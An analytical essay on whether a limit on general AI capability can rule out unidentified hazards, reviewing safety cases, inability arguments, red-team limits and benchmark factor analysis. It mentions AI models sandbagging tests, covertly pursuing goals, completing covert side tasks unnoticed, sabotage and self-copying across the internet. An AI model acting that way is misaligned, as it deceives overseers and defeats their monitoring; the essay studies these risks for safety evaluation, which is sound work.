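# Whether a limit on general capability can rule out AI hazards nobody has identified

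## Capability ceilings, hazards and safety cases

A capability ceiling is a proposed level of general ability for an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its advocates argue that a model below that level cannot cause severe harm, even by means nobody has thought of. The idea matters chiefly to people who write and review safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted the practice after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers had mostly shown safety by following fixed design rules, and critics objected that these rules did not push anyone to ask whether the whole system was safe. Reviewers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until the developer's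 argument convinces them otherwise.

In those industries the safety argument addresses each hazard on a list, so the list has to be complete. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers compile it, using methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. These methods work because someone specified every part of the system. Language model developers instead train a model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and find out afterwards what it can do rather than specifying its abilities in advance. They also tend to release it to large numbers of people who may use it for almost anything, as Buhl and colleagues note, so there is no fixed list of uses to derive hazards from.

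Even careful lists of hazards have gaps. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) says that red teams, groups that play the attacker, "will inevitably miss threat vectors." It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that the people checking them may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave had similar concerns after studying the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, and proposed that engineers write "risk cases", which look for ways the system could fail. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators commission a risk case from outside experts and weigh it against the developer's safety case. This should identify more hazards, but it wouldn't show whether any were still missing.

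Google DeepMind's rules for its own models show how a hazard can be left out even after somebody has named it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company sets danger thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. There is also an exploratory approach to misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers of the company's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that the framework does not cover a person misusing a misaligned model. It also leaves out plain mistakes and harms that arise from many AI agents interacting,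 although Google DeepMind had described both elsewhere.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made completeness an explicit step in its argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment risk on eight claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic deserves credit for stating this claim openly, but it is hard to support with tests because a test can only cover a route to harm that somebody has already identified.

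### How a ceiling would get round the list

A model might be able to write an email or repair a short program but unable to keep a day-long plan on track, because over several hours it loses count of what it has done, repeats steps and overlooks its own errors. If every way of killing hundreds of people takes at least a day of coherent work, that model cannot kill hundreds of people on its own, and nobody has to list the possible plans to reach this conclusion. The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption about time. It also depends on the model working alone, since a person could hold the plan together and give the model only the pieces.

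In this reasoning, a hazard is a way a system could lead to harm, whether or not anyone has named it. A threat route is one particular sequence of steps from a model's use or behaviour to the harm. For example, help with biological weapons is a hazard, and one threat route within it is that a novice asks a chatbot for a recipe, buys the materials and releases the product. The same hazard has many other routes, so a developer could name every hazard and still miss most of the routes.

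General capability is what a model's scores on many different kinds of task have in common. Evaluators can summarise it in a capability index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and a ceiling could be a value on such an index. Any score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model that fails with a plain prompt may pass with better instructions, extra software or a little more training, so too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. What a model can do in the world also depends on its affordances, which are the tools, permissions, money, contacts and running time that a deployment gives it. The same model can do much more when it runs a company's servers for a month than when it is limited to a chat window.

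How low a capability ceiling must be depends on what counts as severe harm, which has no agreed definition. Google DeepMind had called the question "the purview of society". Its outside reviewers replied that society has reached no consensus and that nobody can review a safety case until the developer states the scale of harm it covers. They adopted their own thresholds for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Others use higher figures. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe, while Buhl and colleagues speak of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a model far too weak to help kill ten thousand people could still be able to help kill two hundred.

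A definition of harm also needs a tolerable probability. In a sketch meant only as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues count the risk as unacceptable if the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. No evaluation can measure a probability that small directly, so showing that a system meets even a modest-looking safety objective depends mostly on argument.

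### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four families, which they illustrate with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe under restrictions such as monitoring, just as a robber in jail could not reach the diamond. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the model could do great harm but claims that it will behave as intended, like a robber who could steal the diamond but does not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the word of AI advisers at least as credible as human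 judges, as the diamond's owner might rely on a head of security whom the owner has good reason to believe.

Developers first relied on inability arguments, partly because the evidence for them looked good. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that existing systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing catastrophes in any setting they might plausibly end up in. The argument was also easy to make, because companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities and could continue without solving any deep research problem. It did not require working out a model's motives or trusting a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls inability the implicit argument behind every use of capability tests to show that a system is safe.

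Clymer and colleagues did not expect developers to be able to rely on capability testing for long. They rated it strong on practicality and on the confidence it could give, but weak on "scalability", meaning how well it would work for more powerful systems. An AI able to do half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also be able to earn money and copy itself across the internet, which is one of the abilities developers test for. They predicted that developers would move on to safety arguments based on control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

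These inability arguments mostly still depend on an incomplete list of hazards. In the standard form that Clymer and colleagues give, a red team lists strategies for causing harm and then designs safe stand-in tasks for them. The conclusion covers unlisted strategies only if the red team is about as inventive as the attackers. A capability ceiling is meant to cover more, including strategies that no red team has found.

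The claim that a limit on general capability can rule out even unidentified hazards is easy to believe about a very weak model. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they still want a wide safety margin in case someone later builds software that makes it more dangerous. The claim is harder to support for more capable models. AISI advises placing less confidence in an inability argument as test results approach the danger threshold, because it then matters whether the tests reflect real capability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is underperforming on purpose.

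In a pilot study of sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) judged that its model Claude Opus 4 lacked the capabilities to carry out complex sabotage reliably while avoiding detection. Anthropic was also moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals. It found these general points reassuring about most of the likely routes to sabotage but not "sufficient on their own", and also analysed the main routes one by one.

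### Inability claims in December 2026

For the strongest models, inability arguments now cover some hazards and have failed for others. The clearest failure is in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and on releasing it, OpenAI (2026) called it the company's first model to reach that level. The August announcement was enough to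 end the inability argument, because the developer carries the burden of proof. Such an argument fails once the developer can no longer rule the capability out, even if nobody has yet shown that the model has it.

Google's position on cyberattack is less settled. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capability but stayed below the critical level. Google can still claim that the model lacks the critical capability, but AISI's view is that confidence in such a claim should shrink in this range.

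Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold in two forms, Fable with extra safeguards for general use and Mythos with fewer for vetted users. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic accepts that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1, and it relies on safeguards to address that risk. It still argues that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic had already called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it holds the view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

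November's Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams worked on difficult biological problems with the model's help. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. The complaint seems fair, because if nobody sets the failing score in advance, a passing score is evidence that the model lacks the capability only to the extent that the reader trusts whoever judged the result.

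The automation of AI research is more contested. Anthropic judges Mythos 5.1 to be "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and the risk to be low. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, and points to a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 times. A model that is a poor substitute for researchers can still make them much faster, so a claim that it can't replace them does little to address concerns about faster research.

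Anthropic's case on misalignment also starts with a claim about what its models can't do. Its August report first claims that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do harm without detection. In September, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks unnoticed. It treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

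A capability ceiling needs a measure that still distinguishes between models near the level where the danger begins, which existing tests sometimes fail to do. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models had reached the top of its scale) and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic had a similar problem with an unreleased system known as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

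Developers can more easily argue that a model is safe when it is behind the frontier, and these arguments come closest to using general capability as a limit. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 trailed its larger models on almost all capability benchmarks. It argued that Claude Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk partly because the model showed no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Because the limit here is a model already in use, the developer doesn't have to guess at what level of capability danger begins. However, any error in the older model's assessment carries over to the newer one's. By September, Anthropic was rating alignment risk as low rather than very low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

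Inability arguments matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Clymer and colleagues say that any control argument requires the weights to be secured, because a developer cannot monitor or restrict copies that other people hold. Trustworthiness arguments also help little, because anyone can retrain the model to behave differently. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to show that the model would be too weak to cause severe harm even after others have modified it.

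## The argument from weakness to safety

For an open-weight model, the inability claim has to be as broad as Lee and colleagues' example: the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". They pair this claim with evidence that the model's training makes it refuse dangerous requests. That evidence doesn't show that the model is unable to cause harm, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

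### The standard argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the usual argument as a series of premises, which come to this:

1. A red team has identified strategies that users or the model could follow to cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on them, and fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do.
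4. The model will remain unable to do the proxy tasks throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
5. The red team is about as good as the users and the model at finding strategies.

One example is a model that earns money online and copies itself across the internet until it has large financial resources. The proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. If the model can't do this even after training on examples of people doing it, the developer concludes that it could not support itself on the internet.

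The conclusion follows only if success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states this condition and notes that an unanticipated way of doing the dangerous task breaks the argument. For example, a model that gets stuck on Mechanical Turk's sign-up page might still earn money by selling code. Statistical checks on proxies only partly help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to validate a proxy by how well it predicts performance on similar tasks, and gives an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of a pass mark. A proxy that just reaches this mark accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance, so many of those who do badly on it could still do well on the real task.

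The premise about the red team's skill is even harder to support. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares the red team's labour and skills with those of the attackers. Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for and are probably more skilled. But if the model's weights are public, better methods could make it much more dangerous over time, and a developer probably cannot assemble a red team to match "the entirety of the ML research community".

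Even a red team as skilled as the attackers could miss strategies that the attackers find. Suppose 100 strategies would work, and the red team and the attackers each find 80 of them independently. On average, the attackers would find 16 of the 20 that the red team missed, and they need only one that the model can carry out. Real groups would overlap more, since both would start with the obvious ideas. Even so, the argument is secure only if the red team has found every strategy that matters, so the premise about its skill amounts to a claim that its list is complete.

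Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, make a similar demand of developers who want to show that a model could not do harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The developer must account for every capability that could let the model cause harm, and no agreed procedure exists for checking this. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify a claim of completeness for human misuse, if its experts can find every route to harm that malicious people could. They consider this much harder for a model acting on its own, because it may find routes that people do not.

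Barnett and Thiergart say that for future models, a developer needs either a comprehensive map of possible threats or a robust argument that the model won't be able to exploit the unanticipated ones. A capability ceiling is an attempt at the second option. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar argument on a smaller scale, in which a developer could test a model's planning ability and argue that it is too poor a planner to devise strategies the red team missed. This argument doesn't cover strategies that a person gives the model.

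### The general claim

In symbols, let h be any hazard that could lead to severe harm, whether or not anyone has named it. Let r(h) be the lowest level of general capability at which a model could cause severe harm through h. Most hazards contain many threat routes, so r(h) is the requirement of the easiest one. Let c be the capability ceiling, and let g be the model's capability under the best elicitation that anyone could manage. The argument is then:

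1. For every hazard h, c < r(h).
2. The model is below the ceiling: g < c.
3. Nothing in the deployment makes up the difference between g and r(h).
4. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm through any hazard.

The argument is valid, so any flaw must be in its premises. Testing can support the claim that g is below c, within the limits of elicitation. The claim about deployment depends on the model's affordances, such as tools, money and human help, which can substitute for ability. A model that can't write a program for breaking into a network may still be able to run one that somebody gives it. Developers can withhold affordances, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this becomes less reassuring as models grow more autonomous, because a highly autonomous model could acquire affordances nobody meant it to have.

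The hardest premise to support is that the ceiling lies below every r(h). It covers hazards that nobody has thought of, so no list of known hazards can prove it. Suppose a developer has studied 50 hazards and found that none requires a capability below 7. The ceiling must then be below 7, but a 51st hazard might require only 4. New discoveries can only lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged. This assumes that someone can work out r(h) for the known hazards, although *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that determining even one threshold for bioweapons takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling".

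The economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) explains that frontier AI is more difficult because people can't complete the list either, since nobody has conceived of some of the relevant events. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still counted the systematic identification of unprecedented events as an open problem.

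OpenAI's safety policy acknowledges that such events are possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its definition of Critical capabilities, which covers those that carry a real risk of creating a "qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to severe harm unlike any seen before. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if someone can identify a causal path from it to severe harm, so someone has to imagine the unprecedented threat before the company starts testing for it.

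*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a list in a more promising way. For cyberattack, it advises developers to concentrate on the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with anything harder. This amounts to looking for the lowest r(h) directly, which seems reasonable for conventional attacks because past experience shows which ones are easy. The paper accepts that the risk models for novel attacks may be impossible to foresee. It therefore proposes watching for such attacks after release and revising the safety case when one appears, which works only if the first novel attack is small enough to learn from.

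We can sometimes prove a claim about cases nobody has seen. Balesni and colleagues mention that GPT-2 cannot process audio, which is clear from its design and training data without any test. GPT-2 therefore cannot do any task that depends on hearing, including tasks nobody has invented. Similarly, a capability ceiling could rule out unidentified hazards only if the model lacks something that every severe harm requires. Low general capability is a much vaguer deficiency than the inability to process audio, partly because general capability combines many different abilities.

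### When capability has several parts

Suppose a model scores 3 for planning, 8 for knowledge and 4 for tool use. Its average is 5, which puts it under a ceiling of 6. If a hazard requires 2 for planning, 7 for knowledge and 3 for tool use, the model exceeds each requirement and could cause the harm even though its average is under the ceiling.

The ceiling in this example is too high. The weakest model that could meet the hazard's requirements would score exactly 2, 7 and 3, for an average of 4, so r(h) is 4 and the ceiling should have been below 4. A hazard that requires 7 for knowledge and nothing else would need an even lower ceiling, because its r(h) is about 2.3, or 0.7 if the index averaged ten abilities instead of three. Including more abilities may make the average a fairer summary of a model, but it also makes a dangerous strength easier to miss.

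A developer could apply the limit to the model's highest score instead of its average. The hazard that requires 2, 7 and 3 would then have an r(h) of 7, and the model in the example, which scores 8 for knowledge, would rightly fail. However, the limit would also rule out many harmless and useful models, such as one that knows a great deal but can do very little with it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's profile of abilities with a task's profile of demands, rather than comparing averages. In its example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 fails a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability falls short, even though its average ability (2.25) exceeds the task's average demand (1.25). Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, predictions based on demand levels were better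 than those of standard methods, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

Profiles would be a firmer basis for a safety case if one weak ability were always enough to make a model fail. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use a formula that estimates a system's chance of success from the gap between its ability and the task's demand on each dimension the task uses. At one extreme, the formula averages the gaps, so strengths offset weaknesses. At the other, it counts only the worst gap. With the formula's constant term at zero, Zhou and colleagues' example has a 62% chance of success if the gaps are averaged and 12% if only the worst one counts. Prunty and colleagues chose an intermediate setting, which would give 21%, because it worked well on simulated systems. They leave the question of whether real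 tasks follow the same rule to future work. Until that is established, a developer can't be sure that a single weak ability will make a model fail.

Prunty and colleagues also found that real models are very uneven. Among six systems from Google and OpenAI, scores varied much more between abilities than between systems, although the scales for different abilities are not strictly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70 across eight abilities and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.38, but on planning and simulating actions they scored 4.25 and 2.37 respectively. Comparing only the averages would miss most of this difference, in an ability that matters a good deal for autonomous harm.

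Treating general capability as a single number may still be good enough for some decisions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand, and want developers to justify the ones they rely on. The single number is probably true enough for GPT-2, which is weak at nearly everything, but it is much harder to justify for a model that combines expert knowledge with poor planning.

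### Competence, error, access and scale

The formal claim also assumes that every hazard requires some meaningful minimum of capability. Conventional safety engineers do not assume this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) take from that field the definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which does not mention capability. They observe that safety cases for frontier AI have instead focused on what the models can do.

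Some hazards arise from competence, when a model causes harm by doing something difficult well, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. A weaker model is less dangerous in this respect, and a weak enough one poses no such danger. A capability ceiling makes sense for hazards of this kind.

Other hazards arise when a model makes mistakes in a setting where they can do serious harm. A hospital's model might miscalculate doses, for example. A weaker model may well be more dangerous here, so limiting capability offers no protection and could increase the risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm without any misalignment, and cites software failures in which a single faulty change was enough to cause such harm.

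Hazards of access come mainly from what the model can reach. A system with permission to change the software on millions of computers needs no unusual skill to break them. Hazards of scale arise when a great many copies or users take the same minor action, as when thousands of trading programs sell at once. A score for one model's ability doesn't measure its permissions or the number of copies running.

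These causes often combine. Access, for instance, can reduce the competence an attack requires, because a model that already has an administrator's password doesn't have to steal one. But a ceiling directly limits only competence, so an advocate of ceilings would do better to limit the claim to hazards of competence. The developer would then need separate arguments about error, access and scale, and could not base them on the model's low scores.

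### The argument from resistance

A ceiling could well work for hazards of competence, because attempts to cause large harms usually meet resistance. Someone who wants to poison a city's water has to get into the plant's systems, avoid the security staff, defeat the automatic safeguards and deal with engineers who notice odd readings and switch to manual control. Each obstacle requires a different skill, and the defenders adapt. A model that is excellent at one part of the job and poor at the rest will probably get caught.

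If this is true of all severe harms that depend on competence, it solves two of the problems with a ceiling. Lopsided hazards, which require one strong ability and little else, are no longer a concern, and the developer has a lower limit for r(h) that applies even to hazards nobody has named. For example, if overcoming resistance always takes at least a 5 in each of planning, knowledge and tool use, no hazard can have an r(h) below 5 on the average of the three.

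Resistance also magnifies the effect of small weaknesses. A model that gets past each of ten independent obstacles 80% of the time will get past all ten about 11% of the time. If its chance at each obstacle is 50%, its chance of getting past all ten falls to about one in a thousand. Repeated attempts weaken this protection. Even at 50% per obstacle, a model that made a thousand independent attempts would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that its failures did not alert anyone.

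*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses an example to support the idea that breadth matters. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and highly intelligent, but its skills would be so narrow that it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control. The example is convincing for loss of control, which would require the car to do many things besides driving. But a fault shared by a whole fleet could still kill many people, so the example does not show that the car is safe in other ways.

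Google DeepMind used a form of the argument from resistance in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. It concluded that a misaligned model under comparable oversight would have to be as good at concealment as the best humans. The outside reviewers called this an "intuitive analogy" and noted that Google DeepMind had provided no worked examples or case studies. Their criticism seems right. Another problem is that successful sabotage may be rare because few people attempt it, since most employees don't want to ruin their employer and those who do could go to prison. Its rarity would then be weak evidence about how much skill it takes.

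The argument is also weaker for misuse than for a model acting alone. Getting past resistance may take broad skill, but a person can supply some of that skill and the model the rest. A capable criminal who lacks only knowledge of chemistry can do the planning, buying and hiding, and use the model for the chemistry. The model's average score would then be a poor guide to what the criminal could do with it.

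A single model below the stated ceiling would refute the general claim if it could cause severe harm through its own competence, in a deployment that the developer had said was safe. A red team could identify such a model before any disaster by showing, in a realistic simulation with active defenders, that it can complete every step of a route to severe harm. Cases in which people of modest and narrow ability overcame ordinary resistance and caused harm on that scale would undermine the main reason for believing the claim, though they would not refute it.

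Harm from error, access or scale would refute the claim that a weak model cannot cause severe harm by any route, but not the narrower claim that it cannot do so through competence. Someone defending a ceiling may therefore be tempted to reclassify every counterexample, for instance by blaming the model's access whenever a weak model does serious damage. The narrower claim is testable only if the developer states the ceiling, the permitted affordances and the rule for deciding what counts as competence before anyone looks for counterexamples.

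## Inferring weakness on untested routes

A developer can test a model in perhaps a few dozen domains, but a capability ceiling has to hold in all the others too. Suppose the model does badly at chemistry and at breaking into networks. If models that are weak in those domains are nearly always weak elsewhere, the results are evidence that the model is also weak in domains nobody tested. If abilities vary independently, the developer has learned very little about any other domain.

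Psychologists have asked the same question about people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on other kinds, and he proposed that a single variable, g, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists agree on the pattern but still dispute its cause. Some think g is a real capacity that makes people good at many things. Others think it is an index that summarises many overlapping abilities without causing any of them. If g is only an index, it need not hold for anything outside the tests used to compute it.

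### Finding a common factor

To look for a common factor in AI models, researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Scores might run from 60% to 95% on an easy benchmark and from 2% to 30% on a hard one, so the researchers put the columns on a common scale. They subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A rescaled score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other.

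The last step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models, called the first component in principal component analysis. Its share of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) measures how well one number per model summarizes the whole table. Factor analysis is similar but excludes variation specific to each test. When the weights are all positive and roughly equal, researchers usually call the result general capability.

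Comparing these shares between studies takes some care because they depend on the number of benchmarks. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives a share of 63% with four benchmarks but only 51% with 40, so a small set of benchmarks makes the common factor look stronger than it is.

### How much one factor explains

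Early studies disagreed about whether language models have a single common factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, mostly of the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from a public test suite called HELM. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these explained 82% of the variance, and none explained more than about a third. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models. Still, models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. A change that raised one ability may therefore have lowered another, which should worry anyone who relies on a single number.

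Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor in a sample of 591 models. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. However, nine of the tests came from one multiple-choice battery, MMLU, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two tests made from the same set of elementary mathematics questions, so scores in one domain may be a poor guide to scores in another that looks similar.

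In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied the scores of 77 open models without chat training on eight benchmarks, which covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

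Ruan and colleagues then used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, working through tasks in many steps. This seems to support a ceiling, but only for tasks that testers have already tried. The method fits a separate curve for each task, using weaker models' results on that task, so it cannot forecast how a stronger model will do on a task nobody has tried.

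The common factor may also partly measure model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. A statistical model that accounted separately for size fitted the results better and no longer needed that factor. If Kearns is right, the common factor predicts well as long as models differ mainly in size, but would predict less well for a small model trained heavily on one subject.

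The best-known current measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks, estimates the difficulty of each from models that have taken several of them, and gives models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The scale has no maximum and is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI's November 2025 analysis of the scores behind the index, found that the first component captured about half of the variance. That is much less than Ruan and colleagues found, probably in part because the benchmarks were more numerous and more varied.

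Epoch AI has also published the correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two on coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but the figures ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark contributes to the index score it is compared with, whereas an untested domain does not.

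Later results are mixed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. He also divided models by release date, using four benchmarks. One component then explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later group has only four models, far too few to establish a trend. But a limit on general capability would have to work for recent models, and only this comparison isolates them.

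The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the population of models. A correlation in this field describes a particular collection of models and tests, and may not hold if either changes.

### What the common factor misses

After removing the first component from its data, Epoch AI found a second, of borderline statistical significance, that combined strength at working through computer tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as typical of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

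Epoch AI used the finding to compare two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them together because customers want many of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

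A capability ceiling works best in the deep world, where a low score on the index would mean low ability everywhere. In the contingent world, a dangerous ability that no customer pays for would probably be weaker than the index suggests, but one close to a profitable product might be much stronger. Skill at finding software flaws is an obvious candidate, because developers compete to sell models that write and repair code.

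A model that is no more capable than another overall can still be stronger in a particular domain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index restricted to software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164. This weakens Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 5 was safe partly because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Epoch AI also keeps a separate index for cyberattack and defence, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses to compare open and closed models. Epoch AI evidently prefers a specific index to its general one for a hazard that people already worry about.

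A model's score on the general index can also change even if the model does not. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than Lee had, most likely because new benchmark results had come in. If a regulator had set a ceiling of 165, the same model would have gone from passing to failing.

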